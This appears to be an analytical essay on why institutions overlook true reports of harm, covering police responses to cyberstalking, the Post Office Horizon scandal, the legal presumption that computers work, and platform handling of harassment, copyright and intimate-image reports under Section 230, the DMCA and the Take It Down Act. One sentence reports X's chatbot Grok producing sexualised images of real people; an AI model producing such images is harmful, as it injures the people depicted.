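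However, Sheridan and colleagues mention a study of 1,565 stalking victims in which abuse during the earlier relationship predicted extreme violence better than the relationship itself did. Linda had gone out with John for three months and left because they wanted different things. Nothing in the story suggests that he had abused her, so officers who worried less about him may not have been badly wrong. The same judgement would be dangerous if a woman had left a violent man and officers hadn't asked her about the violence. Police risk checklists now prompt them to ask. English officers still rated the former boyfriend's conduct at 8.3 out of 10 as harassment, so the bias leads officers to give a complaint lower priority more than it leads them to deny that anything is wrong.

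### How front-line staff ration their help

Individual beliefs matter less if the organisation gives its staff strong reasons to turn people away. The political scientist Michael Lipsky described those reasons in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), a book about police officers, teachers, welfare workers and others who deal with the public directly. Their services are usually free, so demand tends to exceed the staff and money available. Managers cannot watch every conversation, so each worker has considerable freedom to decide who gets help.

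Workers usually ration help by making it slow and embarrassing to get, for example with long waits, repeat visits and demands for more documents, rather than by refusing outright. They also favour cases that are likely to succeed by whatever measure their managers use, which Lipsky called creaming. A case against a burglar whom a neighbour has recognised is more likely to succeed than one against an anonymous account run from another state. Over time, workers come to see their shortcuts as good judgement, and may decide that the people they turn away needed help less. In Lipsky's view, these routines become the organisation's policy in practice, even if its written policy differs.

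Telling a victim to come back if the stalker appears in person is a way of rationing police time, because the officer has to do nothing and the victim is left to watch for danger. Asking her to assemble the evidence also rations it. Police told Melissa, another of the London Metropolitan interviewees, to write everything down, but so many messages were arriving that she could not think straight. Elaine limited her own demands on the police, saying she would rather have them out catching "muggers, rapists and all that". Police can ration their time without disbelieving the victim, so an officer can sympathise with her and still send her home.

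Lipsky's account does not easily explain why officers passed up quick remedies. In two cases of e-mail harassment in the 1990s, a federal prosecutor had an FBI agent confront the suspected harasser and warn him that he might be committing a crime. Both men stopped. The Department of Justice did not think warnings could replace prosecution, and two cases prove little, but such a visit takes an afternoon at most, so an overworked officer should have welcomed the option. Officers who told victims to turn off their computers may not have known that a warning could work, or may not have thought the harassment was worth the time.

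### Complaints from outside

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the British sociologist Barry Turner compared the official inquiries into three large accidents to examine what organisations had done with warnings beforehand. One accident was at Aberfan, Wales, in October 1966, when a heap of colliery waste slid down a mountain on to a village school and nearby houses. It killed 144 people, 116 of them children. Local people had worried about the heap for years, and a council engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school.

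In January 1968, at Hixon in England, an express train hit a lorry carrying a 120-ton transformer slowly over an automatic level crossing, and eleven people died. The haulage firm had written to British Railways after one of its vehicles had a narrow escape at a similar crossing, and received a dismissive reply.

In both cases, Turner saw that an organisation's staff shared a view of which dangers mattered and assumed that they understood those dangers better than any outsider. That assumption is usually right, but it can lead staff to treat a complaint as a public relations problem and settle it with a reassuring letter. An outsider may also describe the danger in the wrong technical terms, and an expert may then correct the mistake without looking at the hazard. Meanwhile, warning signs pile up unnoticed during what Turner called the incubation period of a disaster.

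Turner's method has an obvious weakness because he began with disasters. The Coal Board and British Railways must also have received many letters about dangers that did not exist, which official inquiries had no reason to describe. His cases therefore show how an organisation can miss a true warning, but not what share of outsiders' warnings are true. An organisation has to investigate some of these warnings to learn that share.

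### The fallacy of centrality

The American sociologist Ron Westrum studied why doctors took so long to recognise that parents were beating their children. In 1946 the radiologist John Caffey described six infants who had both bleeding around the brain and broken limbs, with no adequate explanation for their injuries. Doctors began to conclude widely that parents were responsible only after 1962, when the paediatrician Henry Kempe and his colleagues published *The Battered-Child Syndrome*.

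In *Social Intelligence About Hidden Events* (1982), Westrum traced part of the delay to what he called the fallacy of centrality. Paediatricians saw more injured children than anyone else, and assumed they would know if parents were causing the injuries. But their position helped only if the information reached them, and violent parents had every reason to lie, their victims were often too young to talk, and a family could go to a different hospital each time. Because doctors were confident that they would have known, they did not ask, and so they learned nothing that might have changed their minds. Westrum thought the fallacy also made experts hostile to the evidence. Accepting it meant admitting that they had misjudged parents they had met and trusted.

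A police chief in 1999 who had never seen a cyberstalking case could reason in the same way. But most victims probably never went to the police, so a lack of reports was poor evidence that cyberstalking wasn't happening. If the fallacy is at work, cases should appear once somebody looks for them, and the caseloads in New York and Los Angeles are at least consistent with that. Companies that run AI systems hold far more data than any police force did, so they could be more tempted to assume that a harm they haven't seen isn't happening, although Yan and colleagues' figures suggest that automated monitors miss a lot.

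### The Post Office and Horizon

Unlike the police, who received reports of harm done by others, the UK Post Office received complaints about its own computer system. The Post Office is a state-owned company whose local branches are mostly run by self-employed subpostmasters. In 1999 it began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office held the subpostmaster responsible. It also investigated and prosecuted many subpostmasters itself.

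According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from faulty Horizon software. There had been only 90 convictions in the previous 11 years. Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions with a special Act in May 2024.

A tenfold rise after new software arrived ought to have made somebody suspect the software. But the Post Office could read the same figures as proof that Horizon was catching thieves whom paper accounts had missed, and each conviction seemed to confirm this. The subpostmasters were outsiders in Turner's sense, contractors with no software training who were contradicting the software's owner. Many later testified that helpline staff had told them nobody else was having this problem. This kept them from learning about each other, and it meant that the Post Office assessed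 each complaint separately, as the word of one shopkeeper whose credibility was in doubt.

Ignorance does little to excuse the Post Office's conduct after July 2013. That month Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that an expert witness from Fujitsu had known about bugs in Horizon and failed to disclose them to the courts. The Post Office kept defending the system until 2019, when 555 subpostmasters won a High Court ruling against it. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer who campaigned for them, said in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence.

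The Post Office may not have changed much. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which also had faults. According to Beamish, the Post Office said it had no information about Capture when he first raised the matter, and then found grounds to oppose the first appeal against a Capture conviction. The woman convicted in that case has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, June 2026) reported that an influential group had told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that the Capture convictions were unsafe.

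### The presumption that computers work

English law made the Post Office's position much stronger. Until 2000, anyone relying on a computer's output in court had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been working properly or any fault had not affected the result. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended in 1997 that Parliament repeal this rule. Since the repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the presumption as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise.

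A defendant can rebut the presumption by producing evidence that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was not. But the evidence of a fault is usually inside the system, and subpostmasters had no access to Horizon's error logs. They had little basis for demanding the logs until they could raise a doubt about the software, which they needed the logs to do.

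The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office argued for the change in the law and then took advantage of it. The article dates that argument to 1999, but the Law Commission had finished its consultation by 1997, before the Post Office installed Horizon across its branches. So the Post Office probably wanted to make prosecutions easier in general, not to protect a faulty system. The old rule might not have saved the subpostmasters anyway. Courts had allowed prosecutors to satisfy it with a witness who knew how the machine was used but had no expertise in computers, and the Post Office could easily have found such witnesses.

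Ministers have resisted changing the presumption because of the work this would create. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, quotes two of them in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, said that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, and his Labour successor, Baroness Jones, warned of delays in every type of court. Their worry is fair if the law treats every text message as computer evidence. The government's 2025 consultation suggested avoiding this problem by changing the rule only for evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of an AI system, and leaving out messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

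That consultation closed in April 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption and let courts admit computer evidence only if it was unchallenged, could not reasonably be challenged, or was shown to be reliable. She withdrew it after talks with the justice minister, Baroness Levitt. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House he expected Levitt to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure. Parallel Parliament records that he also read out Levitt's own comparison with other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to pass formal tests, and India has a strict statutory process for authenticating evidence. He said the criminal courts in all three countries were still functioning.

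The bill became law that spring as the Victims and Courts Act 2026, without Chakrabarti's amendment (UK Parliament website). *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), which the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee made in June, did not change the parts on expert and hearsay evidence, where a new safeguard would most likely appear. The presumption therefore appears to remain in force. Kidron had asked Levitt how someone who suffers from a glitch can prove it without access to the system that made the error, and that question also remains open.

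### Four explanations compared

Sexism, ignorance, workload and self-protection could each lead an organisation to dismiss a true report. The victims who are disbelieved and the remedies that work would differ with the cause, so the cases can help to show which cause was responsible.

| Explanation | Whose reports it predicts staff will dismiss | What should put it right |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism | Women's, more than those of men with the same complaint | Different attitudes, or different people taking the reports |
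| Ignorance | Anyone's, if the harm is unfamiliar, with mistakes in both directions | Training and experience |
| Workload | Anyone's, if the case is slow and unlikely to succeed | More staff, or cheaper ways to act |
| Self-protection | Anyone's, if the report blames the organisation | An investigator whom the organisation does not control |

The role of sexism is hard to test with the policing evidence, because only nine of the London Metropolitan interviewees were men and Linda was a woman in every version of the experiment. Brenik, Tuluceanu and colleagues point out in *Impact of Perpetrator and Victim Gender on Perceptions of Stalking Severity* that earlier measures of belief in myths about stalking had considered only men who stalk women. A general prejudice against women would not explain why English officers blamed Linda more when John was her ex, but a narrower belief might, such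 as the belief that a man keeps some claim on a woman he has gone out with. Sexism can explain little about Horizon, whose victims included many men.

Ignorance explains the police response in 1999 well, and also that of the officers in 2017 who wrongly thought the law covered a faked picture. It explains the bias towards strangers less well, because officers who had investigated stalking were as biased as those who had not. Experience may not correct a mistaken belief if officers never hear what happened to the people they sent away. By 2014 most officers presumably knew what Facebook was, yet some were still telling victims to leave it.

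Workload is the best explanation of why police so often told people to come back later, and ministers openly cited it as their reason for keeping the presumption. But a busy organisation would be expected to choose the cheapest option, and the Post Office spent more than £100 million fighting people it could have listened to for far less. Self-protection explains that spending, and why the Post Office kept fighting after Clarke's warning. It explains little about an officer's first meeting with a stalking victim, when nobody was accusing the police of anything, although that could change once she complained about how they had treated her.

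This evidence suggests that ignorance and workload were the main causes of the failures in the police cases, and that beliefs about blame affected whose complaints were handled worst. At the Post Office, self-protection mattered more, at least from 2013, and the presumption made it effective. Training and extra staff might have helped Isabel and Gemma, but would have done little for a subpostmaster whose opponent held the logs. Someone who complains to an AI company about its own product is in much the same position as the subpostmaster.

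## Why platforms acted on some reports and not others

People the police had turned away could still complain to the company that carried the abuse. An internet provider or social media platform can delete a post without finding the offender or proving a crime. Yet platforms left many reports of abuse unanswered while responding quickly to complaints about copied films and music. Much of the difference seems to come from the consequences they would have faced for ignoring each kind of report.

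### Complaints to internet providers in 1999

When the Department of Justice looked at internet providers for its 1999 report, most of the big ones had an e-mail address for complaints about abuse, and nearly all banned harassment in their customer agreements. But the department criticised hard-to-find complaint procedures, a lack of follow-up, and vague rules about what counted as harassment. Providers put more effort into fighting spam and "mail-bombing" (flooding a person's inbox) than harassment.

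Spam clogged a provider's own servers and annoyed all its customers, while a stalker troubled one customer, or someone who was not a customer. The department did not make this comparison, but trade associations did object to the cost of acting on harassment. They said that protecting people from it was expensive and difficult, and that new duties might make small providers uncompetitive. That may have been true of small firms, but one major provider received only about 15 cyberstalking complaints a month, up from almost none a year or two earlier. One employee could have handled them all, even if each had taken a full working day.

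### Section 230 and *Zeran v. America Online*

Providers also had little to fear from the courts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress passed in 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. A newspaper can be liable for printing a defamatory letter, but a website is generally not liable for a user's defamatory post. Congress was reacting partly to a 1995 ruling in which a New York court held the online service Prodigy responsible for users' posts because it moderated them. Section 230 therefore also protects services that remove offensive material in good faith.

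The statute did not specify what happens after someone tells a service about a harmful post. A federal appeals court answered that question in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown person advertised T-shirts with jokes about the bombing on an AOL bulletin board. The post told buyers to call "Ken" at the Seattle home of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran received death threats and, at the worst point, an abusive call about every two minutes. He could not change his number because he ran his business from it. He complained to AOL several times, but new advertisements kept appearing.

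Zeran sued AOL for taking too long to remove the posts and failing to screen out new ones. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson ruled that Section 230 protected AOL even after it knew about the posts. He reasoned that if a complaint were enough to create liability, services with millions of users could not investigate every complaint and would delete whatever anybody complained about. They might also stop looking for abuse themselves, because whatever they found could count against them in court.

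Both worries were sensible, but the ruling left Zeran with nobody to sue, since he never learned who had posted the advertisements. AOL could still help people like him, and it did remove at least some of the posts, but it faced no legal penalty for being slow.

### Copyright complaints and the cost of ignoring a report

Section 230 does not cover intellectual property. Copyright complaints come under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which protects a platform from damages for its users' infringements only if it removes the material promptly after a valid notice. The platform must also have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers. An uploader who thinks the notice is wrong can send a counter-notice, and the platform restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. Courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that somebody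 wilfully infringes.

A simple comparison captures much of the platform's choice. Suppose that handling a report costs *C*, mostly in staff time. Ignoring it brings a legal penalty *L* with probability *p*, and may also cost *R* in lost users, advertisers and reputation. A company that cares only about money will handle the report if

*C* < *p* × *L* + *R*

For an ordinary harassment complaint, Section 230 makes *p* almost zero, so the platform's decision depends on *R*. *R* is tiny when the victim is unknown, and larger when she is famous or a journalist has called. For a copyright complaint, *p* × *L* can be large enough that the platform acts no matter who complains. But copyright law still depends on a believable threat to sue. Most of the websites that received copyright requests from Holly Jacobs ignored her, presumably because they did not expect her to sue.

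### The audit of X

In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of complaint directly on X, formerly Twitter. They used AI to make nude pictures of five fictional women, and checked with face-recognition and image-search services that the women did not resemble anyone real. They then opened ten accounts and posted all five pictures from each, for a total of 50 posts.

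The researchers reported the 25 posts from five of the accounts as copyright violations and the 25 from the other five as non-consensual nudity, which X's rules forbade. They filed a separate report for each post in the name of the woman shown, then monitored the posts for three weeks.

| | Reported as copyright violations | Reported as non-consensual nudity |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
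| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, with a mean of 20.3 | Still online after 21 days |
| Accounts that posted them | X temporarily suspended all five | X took no action |
| Notice to the accounts | An e-mail containing the complaint | None |

X's policy at the time called for permanently suspending anyone who originally posted such images, but the company did not apply it.

X probably made only about five separate decisions to remove the 25 pictures, because it took down all the pictures of each woman within minutes of one another. That is still a stark difference from the nudity reports, which led to no removals. A more serious problem with the comparison is that the two reports were not identical. The copyright report contained several sentences of legal language, which the researchers had added after X responded to a shorter version by asking for more information. The nudity form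 required official identification, which the researchers could not supply for invented women, and X may have rejected those reports because it was missing. But X never replied to say so, and a real victim with incomplete paperwork would have heard nothing either.

The audit covered only X over a few weeks in 2024, and all five women were young and white. The posts averaged about eight views, so X might have responded faster to pictures that were spreading. The audit also cannot prove that fear of lawsuits caused the difference, since copyright complaints may be easier to check when the sender supplies a link to the original. Fear of lawsuits is still the most plausible explanation, because X had built a working process for the type of complaint that could cost it money.

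Copyright is a poor substitute for a law about consent, even when it works. The photographer usually owns the copyright, so a woman has no claim if her former partner took the picture. In most cases she also has no claim if someone has put her face on another body. X also passes a copyright complainant's name and street address to the person who posted the image, so a woman who files a complaint against a stalker would give him her address if he didn't already have it.

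### Harassment reports to Twitter in 2014

Before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter acted on many harassment reports that it could legally have ignored. In November 2014 it made a campaign group called Women, Action and the Media an "authorized reporter", which let the group pass complaints to Twitter for special attention. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (Matias et al., 2015) describes the results. In three weeks the group assessed 811 reports and forwarded 161 to Twitter. Twitter suspended 70 accounts, warned 18 and deleted one, so it acted in about 55% of the 161 cases.

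Nobody sent Twitter a matching set of reports from ordinary users, so the figures cannot show how much the group's status helped. But they show that a platform may act without a legal duty. In the terms of the comparison above, *R* was unusually high because harassment of women in the video-game world was in the news and the group had promised to publish what it learned. The group also lowered *C*, because its volunteers had already read the complaints and rejected most of them.

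Matias and colleagues also described how some harassers escaped by posting a threat and quickly deleting it. Twitter wanted a link to the offending message and generally did not accept screenshots, so the victim could no longer prove the threat.

### What an ignored report does to the person who sent it

Psychologists use the term "institutional betrayal" for the further harm an institution does when it responds badly to a trauma suffered by someone who trusted or depended on it. They developed the idea by studying institutions such as universities, churches and the armed forces. A standard questionnaire includes questions about whether the institution denied what happened or punished the person for reporting it.

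In *Platforms as Crime Scene, Judge, and Jury*, Qiwei, Kennon and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to online platforms. Between April and August 2025, they interviewed 13 adults in the United States who had reported non-consensual intimate images. One woman's pictures stayed on Tumblr for two weeks, and by then people had copied them to other sites. "At that point I was like, this is my life forever now," she said. Another participant filled in Google's removal form four to six times because websites kept reposting the pictures.

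Several participants had trouble fitting what had happened to them into the categories on a reporting form. Someone had stolen one participant's erotic photographs, used them to impersonate the participant on Instagram and tried to sell sex to the participant's followers. Instagram's form allowed only one category, so the participant searched online for advice on whether impersonation, harassment or inappropriate content was most likely to work. The participant reported the account every day and asked friends to report it too. Instagram eventually disabled the account for three days.

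Another participant reported a man on Discord who had offered her money for sexual images when she was a minor. The server's moderators banned her for "unsafe activity". When she later complained to Reddit, she left out parts of the story in case Reddit banned her too, so Reddit had less information. But a teenage volunteer who moderated another Discord group removed the man within hours of seeing her screenshots. The volunteer would not have been fined for ignoring her, but he ran a small group and probably had very few complaints to read.

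The interviews are better evidence of how reporting goes wrong than of how often it does. Thirteen people are too few to show how often platforms fail, and the researchers recruited some of them through a victims' organisation and through accounts that other victims follow. The researchers also began their analysis with the questionnaire's list of betrayals, which made betrayal easier to find.

Differences by legal representation and age support the liability explanation. Platforms responded much faster to the few participants who had lawyers, although one lawyer still needed almost seven weeks and several lawsuits to get a sender's details from Instagram. The three participants who could stop reporting within about a day had all been minors at the time. Among the adults whose cases had ended, the times the researchers recorded ranged from several months to between two and three years. Sexual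 images of children are illegal to possess, and Section 230 gives platforms no protection against federal criminal law. However, two other minors waited for months, so the evidence from age is only suggestive.

### Reporting forms in 2026

Between February and May 2026, Harlan, Jo and Crockett followed the steps for reporting NCII on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, Reddit, X and Google Search. *Mapping the Burden* records what each screen asked for and where it led. They still found all three faults that the Department of Justice had described in 1999.

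It was often hard to tell which complaint route to use. Facebook and Instagram placed non-consensual intimate imagery under headings such as "Bullying, harassment or abuse", and TikTok placed it under "Violence or abuse" or "Sexual content". Snapchat asked people to report both in the app and on a separate web form. Only Reddit used "Non-consensual intimate media" as a main category. The written rules were also vague. No platform defined consent, and X's policy still referred to pictures "taken" without consent, which describes hidden-camera pictures better than AI-made fakes.

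Follow-up was the worst of the three. None of the seven gave a clear timetable or a way to ask questions. Harlan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by the charity Refuge in which more than half of the people who had reported this kind of abuse never got a reply. While TikTok and X reviewed a report, they hid the picture from the person who had reported it but left it visible to everyone else, so a victim who checked could easily conclude that it had been taken down.

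Most platforms lacked a clear heading on their reporting menus, even though adding one costs almost nothing. But better forms bring in more reports, and each report costs money to handle. Michael Lipsky described public offices that keep demand down by making help awkward to get, and a confusing form has the same effect whether or not anyone intended it.

Harlan and colleagues tested screens and did not measure what happened to real reports. Crockett also advises companies and victims' organisations, including one that runs a removal tool the paper recommends. Still, anyone with a phone can check most of their observations.

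### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 gave platforms a direct legal reason to act. It makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of an adult without consent, whether real or AI-made, if the publisher intends or causes harm. Separate rules cover images of minors. The Act also gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing that requirement on 19 May 2026 (FTC, 2026).

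The person shown, or someone acting for them, must send a signed request. According to the National Law Review, it must include contact details, enough information to find the image and a short statement that the sender believes in good faith that it was not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image, and must make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The person shown doesn't have to own the copyright, so the woman in a faked picture can use the process too.

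A platform that breaks the rule risks a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. If handling a request costs a hypothetical $20, it is worth handling whenever the chance of the maximum penalty is higher than about 1 in 2,650. That chance depends on a single agency, the FTC, because the Act does not let victims sue platforms. The FTC has opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore requests or have no removal process. FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) also suggests that platforms give each request a number and send updates, which the Act does not require but which would fix one of the faults from 1999.

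The Act has changed what platforms offer. Three days after enforcement began, Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) reported that all the major platforms had set up a process. X, which had ignored all 25 nudity reports in the audit, now has a form for requests under the Act. The agency has also written to companies including Meta, Apple, Microsoft and X, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* by NCOSE, a group that campaigns against sexual exploitation. NCOSE also reports a first criminal conviction under the Act.

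In May the FTC warned 12 companies that they seemed to have no removal process. The companies offered "nudify" tools, which turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC does not appear to have brought a public case against a platform by early December 2026. Its later work includes a December event to explain the law to librarians, which it announced in *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026).

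Nobody seems to have published a measurement of removal times under the Act either. The obvious test would be to repeat the audit of X with the new form. If X now removed the pictures within 48 hours, that would be strong evidence that it hadn't done so before because it lacked a legal duty, since the pictures and the company would be the same. An improvement could also have other causes, such as the public anger after X's own chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people.

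Some images will stay online even if platforms comply with the law. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* points out that many circulate in private groups, where the victim cannot see them, or on sites that are unlikely to cooperate. StopNCII, a free service run by a British charity, lets people create a digital fingerprint of an image on their own device and send only the fingerprint to platforms that have chosen to participate. Those platforms can then block matching uploads, which saves the victim from reporting each copy separately, but an edited copy may not match.

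It is also unclear how the Act fits with Section 230. If the agency sued a platform, the platform might argue that Section 230 still protects it from civil claims over its users' posts.

### False notices and over-removal

A platform that must act within two days may find it cheapest to delete everything people report. Judge Wilkinson predicted this in *Zeran*, and copyright law has provided a test of his prediction since 1998.

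For their 2016 study *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a random sample of automated copyright removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. About one request in 25 targeted material that did not match the work it had supposedly copied. Nearly 30% of requests were questionable in some way, for instance because the use might have been lawful. Questionable requests are not necessarily false, but these rates are high for a system in which senders risk damages if they knowingly lie.

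The audit of X unintentionally showed that the platform would act on false copyright notices. The notices came from five invented women, gave randomly chosen addresses, and claimed ownership of AI-made pictures, which US copyright law generally does not protect. X removed all the pictures named in the notices and suspended five accounts. Qiwei and colleagues had good reasons for the deception and discuss its ethics, but a malicious person could have sent the same notices about somebody's lawful pictures.

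Companies can also overreact to a law by banning a whole category of material. In 2018 Congress removed some of Section 230's protection in cases of sex trafficking, and later that year Tumblr banned almost all nudity. The woman whose pictures had spread from Tumblr had been trying for years to get them removed, and was preparing to sue. The ban removed them, but it also removed artists' work and nude pictures that people had chosen to post of themselves. Qiwei and colleagues attribute the ban to the new law. Apple had dropped Tumblr's app from its store a few weeks earlier over child abuse images, and that may have influenced Tumblr as much as the law did.

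Some of the Act's natural supporters also worry about false notices. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, the victims' organisation that Jacobs and Citron helped to found, warned that the removal process was "highly susceptible to abuse" because it has no safeguards against false complaints. A politician could use it to remove an embarrassing but lawful photograph, or a former partner could use it against a woman who sells pictures of herself. The three sets of rules treat the uploader very differently.

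| Type of report | Deadline for the platform | What ignoring it can cost | How the uploader can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harassment, under Section 230 | None | Usually nothing in court | Only as the platform allows |
| Copyright, under the DMCA | Prompt removal | Damages of up to $150,000 per work | By counter-notice |
| NCII, under the Take It Down Act | 48 hours | Up to $53,088 per violation | The Act provides no procedure |

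The copyright error rates may not apply to NCII. Companies send most copyright requests in bulk, using software that searches for matching titles, while a person who reports an intimate image has usually looked at it. A request to remove an intimate image also requires a signature and contact details, which should deter some pranksters. On the other hand, a moderator can compare a copied film with the original, but cannot tell from a nude picture whether the person in it agreed to its publication.

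Harlan and colleagues recommend that platforms remove a reported image first and check the claim afterwards, with a right of appeal. This is the better choice for most intimate images, because a platform can restore a lawful image after a few days but cannot recall copies that strangers have downloaded. The argument is weaker for a news photograph in the week before an election, because the photograph may not be restored until after the vote.

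The proposal is weak because the law gives platforms no reason to carry out its second half. The Act protects a company that removes a lawful picture in good faith, so the company saves money by never checking. The financial incentive that once led platforms to ignore victims could now lead them to ignore people whose pictures they removed by mistake. Meta's figures show that appeals can matter. Between October and December 2025, users appealed against 894,000 of its decisions on adult nudity and sexual activity, and Meta restored 750,000 items. Without appeals, most of those items would presumably have stayed down. The figures don't measure Meta's overall error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

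Platforms could make both kinds of mistake visible by publishing what they do with each type of report. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks them to add requests under the Act to their regular transparency reports, and Tech Policy Press' *The Take It Down Act Is US Law* recommends that they use the data to improve their decisions. The Act does not require either. Of the seven platforms Harlan and colleagues examined, only X and Reddit published separate figures for NCII. Reddit received 137,536 such reports in the first half of 2025 and acted on 49.7% of them. The published figures do not show whether the rest were false reports, duplicates or genuine complaints that Reddit dismissed.

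## How dismissed reports disappear from the statistics

Reddit could publish how many reports it had received, but in 1999 hardly anyone in the United States could do the same for cyberstalking. The few counts that existed differed widely. The attorney general's office in one midwestern state told the Department of Justice that it got about one inquiry a week and knew of roughly a dozen prosecutions in the previous year. Attorney general's offices in neighbouring states said they had never had an inquiry.

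Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap. One inquiry a week is about 52 a year. If a neighbouring state had as many victims, and they were as likely to contact the attorney general, the probability of receiving no inquiries in a year would be practically zero. Even with a tenth as many victims, the probability would be about 1 in 180.

The department concluded that some agencies lacked the training to see how big the problem was, but there are other possible explanations. Attorneys general do not all handle the same kinds of cases, so victims elsewhere may have gone to someone else. An office that keeps no log of inquiries may say in good faith that it has never received one. News coverage of the dozen prosecutions may also have shown victims where to call. All of these explanations concern how reports were handled, and none requires cyberstalking to have been rarer in neighboring jurisdictions.

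A prosecutor who hears of no cases has little reason to train staff or set up a special unit. Victims who do call then get poor advice, and often nobody records the call. Other victims hear that calling is pointless. So the next year's count is low again, which seems to confirm that the prosecutor was right to spend the money elsewhere.

The internet providers' trade group opposed reporting duties unless the record fully justified them, but its own members held much of the information such a record would need, because they carried about 75% of the traffic on the main US networks. The department asked the industry to help with data rather than proposing a legal duty to report. It predicted that for the foreseeable future nobody would be able to tell whether cyberstalking was growing, static or declining.

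Reporting duties cost money, so a government needs some reason to impose one. A survey can supply that reason, because researchers can ask people who never complained to anyone. In 1996–97 researchers at the University of Cincinnati telephoned 4,446 randomly chosen women at American colleges. They asked whether anyone had repeatedly followed, phoned, e-mailed or otherwise contacted them in a way that seemed obsessive and made them afraid. The women could answer yes without knowing that this was called stalking. Of those surveyed, 581 (13.1%) said yes, and about a quarter of the incidents involved e-mail.

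### How 10,000 cases become 300

Suppose that a new technology harms 10,000 people in a year. The shares in this table are invented, to show how the losses combine.

| Step | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Suffer the harm | | 10,000 |
| Recognise it as a harm | Half | 5,000 |
| Report it | A fifth | 1,000 |
| Have the report recorded | 30% | 300 |

The official count is 3% of the true figure. Suppose an official sees only 300 cases and cuts the training budget. The next year, staff record 20% of reports instead of 30%. Because victims have heard how others fared, only a tenth of those who recognise the harm report it. The count falls by two-thirds to 100, which looks like an improvement, although the technology has harmed another 10,000 people.

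Better recording has the opposite effect. If staff recorded 60% of reports in the first year, the count would be 600, and the problem would seem twice as bad. A police chief whose superiors judge the force by its crime figures therefore has a reason not to improve recording.

The people who get through all the steps are also unlikely to be typical. Many of the cyberstalking victims interviewed in England went to the police only once they feared for their safety. Records built from such reports would make the harm look rarer and the average case more severe than they really are.

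### When silence is evidence

An organisation that has received no reports may still be right that nothing is wrong. Whether silence is good evidence depends on how likely each case is to produce a report. Call that chance *r*, and the number of cases *N*. Each case goes unreported with probability 1 − *r*, so if the cases are independent, the probability that nobody reports any of them is

(1 − *r*)^*N*

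If there are 1,000 cases and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being reported, there is a 37% probability that no one reports any of them. If the chance is one in 20, at least one report is almost certain.

| Chance that a case is reported (*r*) | Probability of no reports from 1,000 cases | Number of cases at which silence becomes unlikely (below 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90% | About 30,000 |
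| 0.001 | 37% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01 | About 1 in 23,000 | About 300 |
| 0.05 | Practically zero | About 60 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by *r*. An airline can be confident that it has had no unreported crashes, because *r* is close to 1. A company that sells hiring software can conclude very little from a lack of complaints, because rejected applicants may not know that software was involved.

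The formula also tends to make an absence of reports look more reassuring than it is, because it assumes each case has an independent chance of being reported. In practice, the same obstacle often blocks everyone. If a complaint form is broken or open only to customers, thousands of people may fail to report, and additional cases don't make a report more likely.

### Measured under-reporting in medicine

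Using the formula requires an estimate of *r*, and medicine has some of the best measurements. Researchers can monitor patients closely, count the harmful drug reactions they find, and check how many also reached the official reporting scheme. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) collected 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

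Serious drug reactions were also widely under-reported. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median was 95% for serious reactions.

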